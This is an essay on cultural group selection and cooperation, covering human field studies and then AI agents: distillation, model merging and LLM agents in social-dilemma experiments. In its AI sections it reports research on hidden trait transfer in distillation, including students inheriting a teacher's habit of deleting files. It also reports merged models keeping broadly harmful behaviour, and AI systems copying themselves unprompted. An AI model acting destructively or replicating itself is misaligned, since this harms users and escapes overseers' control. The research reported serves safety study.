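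- **Ambiguous reciprocity:** transfer more than an ungenerous partner but less than a generous one. Two such players settle somewhere in between.

Efferson and colleagues simulated 50 populations for each of 936 combinations of scenarios and conditions. Each population had 40 groups of 24 agents, and 8 or 16 members of each group migrated every generation.

#### Repetition alone

In the first scenario, pairs within a group typically play 100 rounds, and groups don't compete. Escalators often take over at first. But once everyone opens with a high transfer, it matters little how an escalator would respond to a low one, so that response changes by chance and some escalators become too forgiving.

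For example, suppose an escalator transfers 0.2 in response to nothing and 1 in response to a full transfer, and its response rises linearly in between. A partner that always transfers 0.9 gets a transfer of 0.92 in response and ends each round with 1.94, which is less than the 2 it would have earned from full cooperation. But if the escalator's response to nothing has drifted up to 0.8, the same partner gets a transfer of 0.98 and ends with 2.06, so it now earns more by holding back a little than by cooperating fully.

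Always transferring 0.9 is a form of ambiguous reciprocity. When such strategies spread, de-escalators soon displace them, and cooperation collapses. Neither 1,000 rounds, nor transfers that quadruple in value, nor adding mistakes to the model prevented this. Cooperation lasted only when the researchers excluded ambiguous strategies, which they see no biological reason to do.

#### Group competition alone

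In the second scenario, each agent plays one round with a member of its own group and one with a member of a paired group, and it can treat the two partners differently. The paired groups sometimes compete, and the group with more resources is more likely to win. A descendant of the winning group then replaces the losing group.

Cooperation evolved only when migration was at the lower of the two rates, the outcome of a contest depended very strongly on the groups' resources, and agents migrated before playing rather than afterwards. Agents who leave after playing take the gains from cooperation with them, so their old group is less able to win.

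Cooperative groups can also end up competing with each other. If groups stay where they are, a winning group's next rival may be its own descendant, which is just as cooperative, so the contest between them does nothing to spread cooperation.

#### Both together

The third scenario adds repeated play within groups to group competition. Together, the two mechanisms often produced far more cooperation than the sum of what each produced alone, so Efferson and colleagues call the effect super-additive. Cooperation could evolve in populations that started out entirely selfish, with high migration, and when the outcomes of group contests depended less on resources.

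Repeated play makes cooperation possible but leaves it fragile. Competition between groups protects it, because groups whose members still cooperate have more resources than groups in which cooperation has begun to break down. In a similar account by Boyd and colleagues, competition between groups selects among outcomes that other mechanisms have made stable or nearly stable.

The groups didn't have to differ much. Only about 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies was between groups, which is similar to the cultural variation between neighbouring countries and between the most distinct clans or territorial sections in Kenya. This is perhaps the best evidence that real groups differ enough to matter, provided that people also interact repeatedly.

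But the model uses the ordinary donation game, not the high-defection version. With b = 2, c = 1 and an average of 100 rounds, the threshold share for tit-for-tat is about 1% in the ordinary game, compared with 44% in the high-defection version. Reciprocity can therefore become established easily in this model, and group competition mainly protects it afterwards. The model also includes only pairs, which are the easiest case for reciprocity. A contest between groups can represent one culture displacing another, but agents within a group compete to reproduce and don't imitate one another.

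#### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then had adults from two farming peoples in the Western Highlands, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the game once. The two peoples lived about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Players knew which group their partner came from but not who the partner was.

Each player received five kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer. The first player transferred between zero and five kina. Before learning the amount, the second player stated a response to each of the six possible transfers, which revealed their full strategy.

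The odds of a first player making a higher transfer were about six times as high with their own people as with outsiders. Second players returned more when they received more, whoever the partner was, and their odds of a higher response were nearly five times as high with their own people. They tended to escalate with their own people and de-escalate with outsiders.

Of the three scenarios, only the combined one reliably produced this pattern. With repetition alone, agents evolved to open low and de-escalate even with members of their own group, and group competition alone usually led to the same result.

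Drawing conclusions about human history from this experiment depends heavily on the model. Judging by its statistics, the experiment included only about 70 pairs, all from two peoples in one region, and a one-shot game can't show how players acquired their habits. They may have learned in their own lifetimes that generosity toward their own people benefits them because they will meet again. Efferson and colleagues argue that this kind of reciprocity wouldn't have lasted without group competition, but they base this on their simulations, not on observations in Papua New Guinea.

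### Copying norms or designing them

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West tested in 2017 whether learning from others makes people more cooperative. Participants played public goods games with different kinds of information about other players. This information never increased contributions and usually reduced them. Contributions were lowest when participants could see what successful players did, because successful players contributed less and participants copied them.

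We would expect this result from payoff-biased imitation within a group. It counts against any simple claim that social learning promotes cooperation, but not against Boyd and colleagues' argument, which concerns norms that are already stable. The experiment suggests that people don't conform strongly enough to maintain a costly behaviour without punishment or reciprocity.

The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people simply absorb their group's norms. It argues that people evaluate rules and change them for their own benefit when they can. Since a person's fortunes often depend on the group's, self-interested people will often choose rules that help the whole group, especially during conflicts. Useful institutions could then arise without a long process in which groups with worse institutions fail.

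Some commentators on the 2016 survey had similar doubts. Jordan and Rand (2016) accept the case for cultural evolution but think the survey neglects explanations in which culture evolves through the success of individuals. Krasnow and Delton, in *The sketch is blank*, go further and see no evidence that cultural group selection explains anything about human cooperation.

The Rendille's friendliness toward the Samburu supports the view that people design norms to suit their interests. Handley and Mathew reply that norms designed this way should forbid the Turkana from raiding neighbouring peoples, because everyone would gain from peace. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana, most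 of them strangers.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because peace between two peoples is a social dilemma. Each side gains by raiding while the other keeps the agreement, so even clear-sighted, self-interested people might fail to make peace. The ban on raiding within such a large population is harder to explain by individual interests. Handley and Mathew acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether group competition produced these norms directly or shaped a human psychology that now leads people to create them.

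There is good evidence that groups enforce their norms. Among the Turkana, men beat and fine warriors of their own age group who act like cowards in a raid. It is much less certain that conformity, or a general readiness to punish any breach of a rule, keeps norms stable, as many models assume. If people enforce mainly the rules that serve them, fewer norms will be stable than those models allow, and harmful ones will be easier to abandon.

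## What is inherited, and what a group is, when agents are copied, fine-tuned or merged

People pick up norms by watching and talking to one another, so nobody ever gets an exact copy of someone else's habits. The *operator* of an AI agent, meaning the company or person that runs it, can make thousands of exact copies, train one agent to imitate another, or blend two agents into one. Most of the theory's concepts still have a counterpart:

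| In human groups | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Group replacement | An operator shuts down a failing group of agents and runs copies of a successful group instead |
| Group-level imitation | An operator trains its agents on the outputs of a more successful group, or adopts that group's instructions |
| Selective migration | Users move their agents from a platform that does badly to one that does well |
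| Mixing rate | The share of instructions, training examples or weights that comes from outside the group |

It is harder to say what exactly passes from one agent to another, and which agents form a group.

### What one agent can pass on

An LLM agent's behaviour depends partly on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and partly on the text it reads. The most important text is usually the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before each task. Agents can also write down strategies for others to follow, or save notes in a shared memory.

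Text is easy to pass on because any model can read it, but two models may act on the same text differently. For example, if both are told to cooperate unless others take advantage, one might stop cooperating after a single defection while the other might never stop. A shared memory reaches all its readers at once, so a good or bad norm could spread through a whole group in one step. Groups that read the same memory will also tend to become alike.

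Copying a model's weights preserves everything it has learned, including responses the original agent never used. Exact copying is therefore the most reliable way to pass on a cooperative policy, but it produces no variation. In living cells, copying DNA introduces at most about one error per ten billion letters, and natural selection depends on such errors. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, find it unclear whether variation among AI systems will also come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. At present, training and rewritten prompts surely change agents far more than corrupted files do.

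### Learning from another agent's outputs

An operator who can't get a successful agent's weights may still be able to collect its outputs and fine-tune another model on them. Engineers call this *distillation* and often use it to make smaller or cheaper models. The original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. If the operator chooses the teacher for its high payoff, distillation is a form of payoff-biased imitation.

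The student may not learn the teacher's full strategy. Suppose the teacher plays tit-for-tat in a group where everyone cooperates. Its record contains only cooperation, as would the record of an agent that cooperates with anyone. A student trained on this record sees no responses to defection and may be easy to exploit. To pass on tit-for-tat, the operator would have to include games against defectors in the training data.

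The student may also learn things that the training data doesn't seem to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. As van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) explain in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, the basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal.
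2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, which have nothing to do with animals.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction.

The student often ends up preferring the teacher's animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed this with freely available models and found a stronger effect for politicians. One student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), human readers and language models that check such training data find little or no trace of the trait.

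The effect does not occur in every model or for every trait. One of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested showed almost none, and in another, students became less likely to name three of the ten animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that only one of four models showed meaningful transfer and that a more complex idea, AI's superiority to humans, did not transfer.

Habits of action can spread in the same way as favourite animals, and they matter more for cooperation. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then gave it harmless tasks such as listing directories. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained student models on the rest. On new tasks where deletion was one of several options, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5%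 of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Some of this increase was independent of the teacher's habit. Even when the teacher had learned to take reversible actions such as archiving, its students chose destruction first 6.9% of the time, apparently because the training had taught them to act at once. When agents could investigate before acting, this general effect nearly disappeared, and the teacher's habit accounted for about 20 percentage points. Results also varied widely by chance, with three runs of the same procedure giving 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The effect also appeared, though it was smaller on average, when teacher and student came from different model families.

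None of these experiments involved a social dilemma. But if cooperation and defection transfer in the same way, an operator who distils another company's best programming agent could also copy how that agent treats others, much as Boyd and colleagues' villagers picked up the fishermen's cooperative habits. This could spread either cooperation or defection, depending on how the most skilful agents happen to behave.

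Conditional habits may be harder to pass on. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to act destructively only after a certain phrase, and its students didn't inherit the habit. The teacher had learned it less firmly, so the result isn't conclusive. Tit-for-tat is also conditional, so distillation from unrelated tasks might spread it less easily than constant defection or unconditional cooperation.

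### Three kinds of group

In most models of cultural group selection, the members of a group both play with one another and learn from one another. AI agents can do one without the other. Thousands of agents may run the same policy without ever interacting, and agents that share a resource every day may have nothing else in common.

#### A company fleet

Suppose several companies each run a fleet of agents, and every agent in a fleet has the same policy. If the policies differ between companies, all the inherited variation lies between fleets, so F_ST is 1. Agents in one fleet may still behave differently because they have seen different things, but they don't pass these differences on. Selection within a fleet can't work against cooperation, because no member has a more selfish policy to copy.

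A good norm can fail to spread from one human group to another because people who adopt it one at a time do worse than those around them who haven't. A fleet of AI agents avoids this problem because its operator can switch every agent to a new policy on the same day.

Fleets still face a social dilemma in their dealings with each other. In a public goods game with multiplier 2 and 64 players in four fleets of 16, a fleet gets back only half of each unit its agents contribute. In a single round, contributing would benefit a fleet only if it had more than half of all the players.

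How much repetition helps depends on what the operator compares. For example, suppose agents from all fleets meet at random in a large population and play the high-defection donation game (b = 1.25, c = 1, d = 0.9). At first everyone defects and earns nothing. Then one operator switches its whole fleet to tit-for-tat. If that fleet makes up a share f of the population, its agents now earn an average of 3.5f − 1 per game, and all others earn 1.25f.

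- The operator earns more than before if its fleet has more than 29% of the agents.
- It earns more than its rivals only if its fleet has more than 44%.

With 35%, its agents earn about 0.23 each and the defectors earn 0.44. An operator that learned from its own results would keep tit-for-tat, but one that copied the most successful fleet would go back to defecting.

#### Independent users

In Willis and colleagues' example, the group is everyone who shares the online service. If users choose their assistants independently, groups differ only by chance, and F_ST averages 1/n for groups of n agents, which is 0.25 for groups of four and less than 0.02 for groups of 64. Cooperation in a single round of the public goods game with multiplier 2 requires an F_ST above 0.5.

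Users also have a reason to choose assistants that defect, since those assistants serve them best. A service could raise F_ST by admitting only assistants with a certain policy, but it would need a way to check what the assistants do.

#### One vendor everywhere

If all agents run the same model with the same instructions, there is no variation, and F_ST is undefined because the total variance is zero. Whether the agents all cooperate or all defect, no group does better than another, so competition between groups cannot favor either behavior. Only the vendor can change the outcome, by changing the model.

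Operators usually add their own prompts and memories to a vendor's model. F_ST can then be zero for weights and high for prompts, so it has to be calculated separately for each thing that agents inherit. Group selection might still act on prompts and memories in a market with one dominant model.

#### Teams with different roles

A group's success may also depend on how its members are organised. In *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits* (2014), Smaldino argues that many advantages of human groups exist only at the level of their organisation, because members have different roles. Most models leave this out because they treat all cooperators as interchangeable.

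A team of AI agents might have one agent that plans, another that writes code and a third that checks the code. Copying only the best member wouldn't reproduce the team's success, but an operator can copy the whole team.

It may be unclear whether a system of many models is a group or a single agent. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that one AI system might consist of dozens of models that start up on demand for brief tasks. For a theory of selection, the answer probably depends on what gets copied. If operators only copy the whole system, it is a single unit of inheritance, however many models it contains.

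### What merging does to differences between groups

Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, starts from models that different people have fine-tuned from the same base model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe it as follows. If W₀ are the base model's weights and Wᵢ those of a fine-tuned version, the difference ΔWᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀ represents what fine-tuning changed. The merged model is

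W = W₀ + λ(α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂ + …),

where λ and the α values set how strongly each change counts. With two models, λ = 1 and both α values at ½, this is the plain average of their weights. Models trained from different bases are harder to merge, because one first has to work out which parts of the two networks correspond.

Assume for now that averaging weights also averages behaviour. If one fleet cooperates 80% of the time and another 20%, and each moves halfway toward their mean, they will then cooperate 65% and 35% of the time. The variance between them falls to a quarter of its original value, from 0.09 to 0.0225.

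The response to selection falls in proportion to the variance between fleets. If a fleet's payoff is 1 plus 0.4 times its rate of cooperation, and fleets grow in proportion to their payoffs, one round of competition between the two fleets raises average cooperation from 50% to 53% without merging, but only to 50.75% after merging. A second merge of the same kind would leave a sixteenth of the original variance. Unlike merging, replacing a failed fleet with copies of a successful one keeps the successful fleet's policy intact.

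F_ST doesn't reflect this loss. It stays at 1 after the merge because each fleet still runs a single policy. The loss still affects selection, which depends on the total amount of variation as well as the share of it that is between fleets.

#### When averaging weights doesn't average behaviour

Behaviour doesn't always change in proportion to the weights. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied models that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical or financial advice. Such models also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, although nobody trained them to. Merging two models with this wider trait in equal parts preserved 95% of it in a version of Alibaba's Qwen and 92% in a version of Meta's Llama. When only one of the two models had the trait, 1% or less remained, rather than the half expected if the trait were simply averaged.

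Other traits switch abruptly. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, merged two large DeepSeek models, one of which writes out its reasoning before it answers. General ability changed gradually with the mix, but the marker that ends the written reasoning was mostly absent until the reasoning model supplied about 50.4% of the weights, and usually present after that.

These differences matter for the two fleets. When each moves halfway toward the mean, it keeps three quarters of its own weights and takes a quarter from the other. Suppose the first fleet has some trait at full strength and the second lacks it. The table shows what would happen if the trait behaved as in these experiments. (Zhou and Rodolà's trait had already vanished when its model supplied 40% of the mix, so the second fleet gets none of it.)

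| How the trait responds | First fleet | Second fleet | Average | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to weights | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| As in Zhou and Rodolà's Qwen model | 51% | 0% | 26% | 26% |
| As in their Llama model | 30% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Sharp switch at an equal mix | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

With a sharp switch, a partial merge changes nothing, but with the Qwen and Llama figures it makes the trait much rarer overall, even though no fleet has outcompeted another. Merging would therefore hinder cooperation if cooperation were the trait, and help it if the trait were defection. The effect may depend largely on whether cooperation or defection is closer to the base model's behaviour.

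Hitit and colleagues merged up to twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Most merging methods produced models that performed much like the base model. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on it, generally by less than 1%. These results suggest that merging many different models can largely erase the effects of fine-tuning, but the benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show what happens to social behaviour.

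Merging can also produce something new. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports on blends of a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly. Most fell along a fairly smooth range between the two, but several were more accurate than the reasoning model and produced shorter outputs. The company Sakana AI (2024) uses evolutionary search to find good ways to merge models, and public merging tools have adopted its method. Operators can therefore combine merging with selection, which might restore some of the variation that averaging removes.

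### Telling selection from copying bias

When merging makes a trait rarer without any competition, this is a *copying bias in variation*, a tendency of the copying step to shift behaviour in one direction. Rewriting text can also introduce this bias. A language model that rewrites another agent's strategy might tend to make it more polite or more cautious, regardless of how well the strategy performs.

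Suppose each rewriting turns a defecting policy into a cooperative one 6% of the time, and a cooperative policy into a defecting one 2% of the time. Cooperation then settles at 75% without selection. An observer who saw it rise from 10% to 75% could easily conclude that cooperators had outcompeted defectors. The bias also makes groups more alike, reducing the variance between them by about 15% with each round of rewriting, so after ten rounds less than a fifth of it is left for selection to act on.

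In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can separate the two processes. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. There were two markets:

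- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units.
- In the token market, agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

An agent left the population when its balance fell below zero. The experimenters replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". They gave the agents no memory or feedback, and did not disclose the payment rule to the agents or to the model that rewrote their prompts. This ruled out planned strategies, so behaviour could change only through the rewriting and survival of prompts.

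A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen members of the population replaced two randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

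Wrong answers became far more common in the token market, which didn't penalise them. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and also got more answers right (correlation 0.82), so selection for short answers removed the working. By the end, prompts in that market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Selection for short answers was still incomplete, because an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens to avoid losing money and the final population was losing about 60 units per agent in each round.

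Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. Without that comparison, the market's whole gain might have been credited to selection. The neutral rise probably occurred because rewritten prompts tended to ask for more careful work. With only ten runs, however, it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and Pilgrim and colleagues say only that they can't rule out a bias. The neutral condition also had more replacements per round than the accuracy market (2 compared with 0.74), which gave any bias more chances to build up, so it may overstate how much bias contributed to the market's gain.

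Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, so selection did have an effect. In the token market, selection outweighed any bias toward careful work. Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute every change to selection except the increase in tokens in the accuracy market.

Selection also reduced variation. Of the 20 original prompts, an average of 6.7 still had descendants at the end of the neutral runs, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 1.3 in the token market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every surviving prompt descended from the same original prompt.

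The experiment didn't test cultural group selection, because it had no groups and the agents never interacted. It also used only one model, and the researchers adjusted some settings after a pilot. But any test with groups needs a similar control, in which groups replace or copy one another at random while the copying procedure stays the same. Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 experiment on cooperation among LLM agents had no neutral condition. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that biased copying might explain the changes they saw.

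### Whether AI systems evolve at all

The biologist Richard Lewontin named three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately met these conditions. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that economic competition will cause AI systems in general to meet them, and that selection will then favour selfish ones.

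Boudry and Friederich reply that the conditions are too weak to support this prediction. Dogs meet them too, but people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich also think that selection weakens when developers share improvements freely, because a system then no longer inherits its traits from a few parents. For cultural group selection, such sharing is equivalent to a higher mixing rate.

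The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that some current techniques are moving toward the second. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread.

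In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that many people developing AI separately are still breeding it, just as medieval farmers bred their crops without a central plan. Because these people have different aims, they should produce many kinds of AI system rather than one selfish kind. Some will breed AI for harmful purposes, but the harm will then come from human intentions.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. Boudry responds that dog breeders, too, worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He then cites Drexler's argument that selection in AI development acts on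 parameters and training procedures, while whole systems face no pressure to survive.

In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. In biology, too, genes get copied and organisms only carry them. AI could therefore evolve through traits or patterns of weights that make people more likely to copy a model, even if no model ever copies itself.

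Boudry and Friederich seem right that Lewontin's conditions alone don't predict selfishness. But cultural group selection doesn't require blind evolution. People also design norms deliberately and borrow them from many sources, and the theory still applies if groups differ in ways that affect which norms spread. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the institute of one *Evolvable AI* author, stresses that AI systems, unlike organisms, could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Human culture has always changed in both of these ways.

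Rana and Singh want regulators to have measurable criteria for when an AI deployment has become able to evolve (*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, 2026). They would assess the whole system around a model as well as the model. That seems sensible, since Pilgrim and colleagues produced large changes in behaviour without altering the model.

What people select for matters more for cooperation than whether they control the copying. Boudry and Friederich point out that a domesticated system needn't be safe, and give the example of military AI that people select for lethality. Users of an online service could also spread defection by choosing the assistants that serve them best, even with every agent fully under human control.

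## Experiments in which AI agents copy successful individuals

Within a group, copying the most successful members usually spreads defection, unless reciprocity, punishment or comparison with a wider population favours cooperators. Since late 2024, several teams have tested LLM agents that copy one another in repeated dilemmas, without competition between groups.

### Advice from the survivors

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents play a donor game for 12 rounds, each starting with 10 units. In every round the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give up. The other receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles from round to round, and no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor.

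Generosity can therefore benefit an agent only through *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those who have helped others. Donors can see what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

Before the game, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence. Afterwards the richer half survives, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write modified versions. A run lasts ten generations, and all its agents use the same model. Vallinder and Hughes ran each of three models five times:

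- With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs.
- With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs but then collapsed.
- With GPT-4o, it fell in all five, although it was so low to begin with that the change was tiny.

All three models are now long superseded.

The researchers measured cooperation by the agents' final wealth, which exaggerates differences in cooperation because gains compound. If every agent always gives away half of its units, the average agent ends with about 390 units. If every agent gives away 90%, the average is about 13,000.

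The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, and the two failed runs with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial cooperation below which a population ends in mutual defection. One would expect this from a conditional strategy, but five runs are weak evidence. Even if the starting level made no difference, the three successful runs would have had the three highest starting levels one time in ten.

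It is also unclear how much of the growth came from selection. In the best Claude run, only six generations had survivors who were more generous than the agents that dropped out, which is close to the number expected by chance. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this copying bias might explain the trends, and they had no neutral condition like that of Pilgrim and colleagues.

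The strategies show how a bias could build up. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with 62% and then gave 19 percentage points more than a weighted average of the donations it could see, up to 89%. If all agents did this, they would soon reach that limit. A GPT-4o agent from the same generation opened with 6%, gave more only if someone had donated over 50%, and never went above 42%. If all agents followed that rule, no donation would exceed 50%, so none would give more.

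In another version, donors could instead spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents became richer on average and more of their runs succeeded, but they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times across all five runs. If the option helped, it must have worked mainly as a threat or by changing the strategies that agents wrote. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer, while GPT-4o agents changed little. Punishment can therefore destroy wealth when agents use it too readily, even though in theory it sustains cooperation.

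### Strategies written before the game

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma before play began. GPT-4o turned these strategies into computer programs, which then played the game. Each player earned 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0.

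The models wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. Cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat, while aggressive ones usually started by defecting. The researchers also varied the prompt. They requested a strategy directly in one version, had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt in another, and described the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, in a third.

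Twelve players then played one another for 1,000 rounds per match, and each player drew a new strategy matching its attitude for each opponent. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced a randomly chosen player. Players with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one attitude was left. If attitudes had no effect on payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the players.

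Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), using 500 runs per setting instead of 100. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), covered four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Newer models have since replaced most of these too. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, as a range across models and prompts. "With noise" means each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

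| Aggressive share at the start | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar, US models | Zúñiga Bolívar, Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| 33%, with noise | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| 67%, with noise | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Without noise, aggressive strategies almost always ended with a smaller share of the population than they started with. Copying success could favour cooperation because a player's payoff was its total over eleven matches. An aggressive GPT-4o strategy outscored the cooperators it met, averaging 2.09 points per round to their 1.55. But two cooperators playing each other earned 3 each, while two aggressive players earned only 1.81.

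These payoffs also explain why the starting share matters. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral GPT-4o players, players with all three attitudes earn an average of 1.94 points per round. That population is exactly at its threshold, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost the same as its starting share. With Claude's strategies, the same mix gives aggressive players 1.51 points and cooperators 1.84, and aggression took over in only 36% of runs.

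An aggressive takeover doesn't always lead to mutual defection. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote strategies directly, aggressive players earned 1 point per round from one another, the lowest possible average for a pair. After the model criticised and rewrote its strategies, they earned 2.43. Aggressive players who started in the majority then took over far more often (59% instead of 12%), but the resulting population was mostly cooperative. Because payoffs differed so little, chance decided more of the runs.

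Noise helped aggression with every newer model and prompt when the three attitudes started out equally common. A reciprocator can't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one, so it either retaliates against a cooperator or tolerates an exploiter. When most agents started out aggressive and there was noise, aggression exceeded its starting share in three of twelve cases with the US models and in six of twelve with the Chinese ones.

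Results varied more among the Chinese labs than between China and the US. With the direct prompt and an even start, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the average was 5% for both countries. Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperation was the most frequent winner in only six of the twelve Chinese cases. The number rose to nine when a different model translated about a tenth of the strategies into code, because cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly tied in many cases. The count is not very informative, since both kinds of strategy cooperate almost all the time.

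A later experiment by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents points the other way, with newer models producing worse outcomes.

### Punishment in the diner's dilemma

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested punishment strategies based on Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order the expensive meal. Eight agents, all using the now superseded Llama 3 70B, ate in two groups of four. Each began with one of four strategies:

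- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish defectors.
- Moralists also punish anyone who fails to punish.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and then cooperate.

After each meal, agents compared payoffs with a randomly chosen agent from either group and were more likely to adopt its strategy if it had done better. When the researchers let the model set the losses from punishment, reluctant cooperators had taken over by the second meal, leaving nobody to punish them. When the researchers instead set the loss at 1 for a punisher and 3 or 6 for its target, reluctant cooperators disappeared, leaving only moralists and cooperator-punishers.

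The result agrees with Boyd and Richerson's model, but the language model had little influence on it. Its choices always matched the assigned strategy, and a formula determined who copied whom. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran each setting only once, for ten meals. At least half of the agents were punishers from the start, so the experiment shows that severe punishment can protect cooperation, but it does not show that punishers can spread when they are rare.

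### Copying peers or voting on a rule

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents share a fish stock that regrows between rounds. They don't know the formula that links their effort to their income. They can punish one another. They also see what a few peers did and how well it went. No rule makes them copy a successful peer, so any imitation depends on how the model responds to this information. Each agent also proposes a rule for the group in plain language, all agents vote, and everyone sees the winning rule.

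A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed. To find out what each kind of information contributed, the researchers removed one or both in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, none of which is still current.

| Information available to agents | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Peers' results only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

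(The last figure follows from the overall average of 21.0 if every condition had the same number of runs.)

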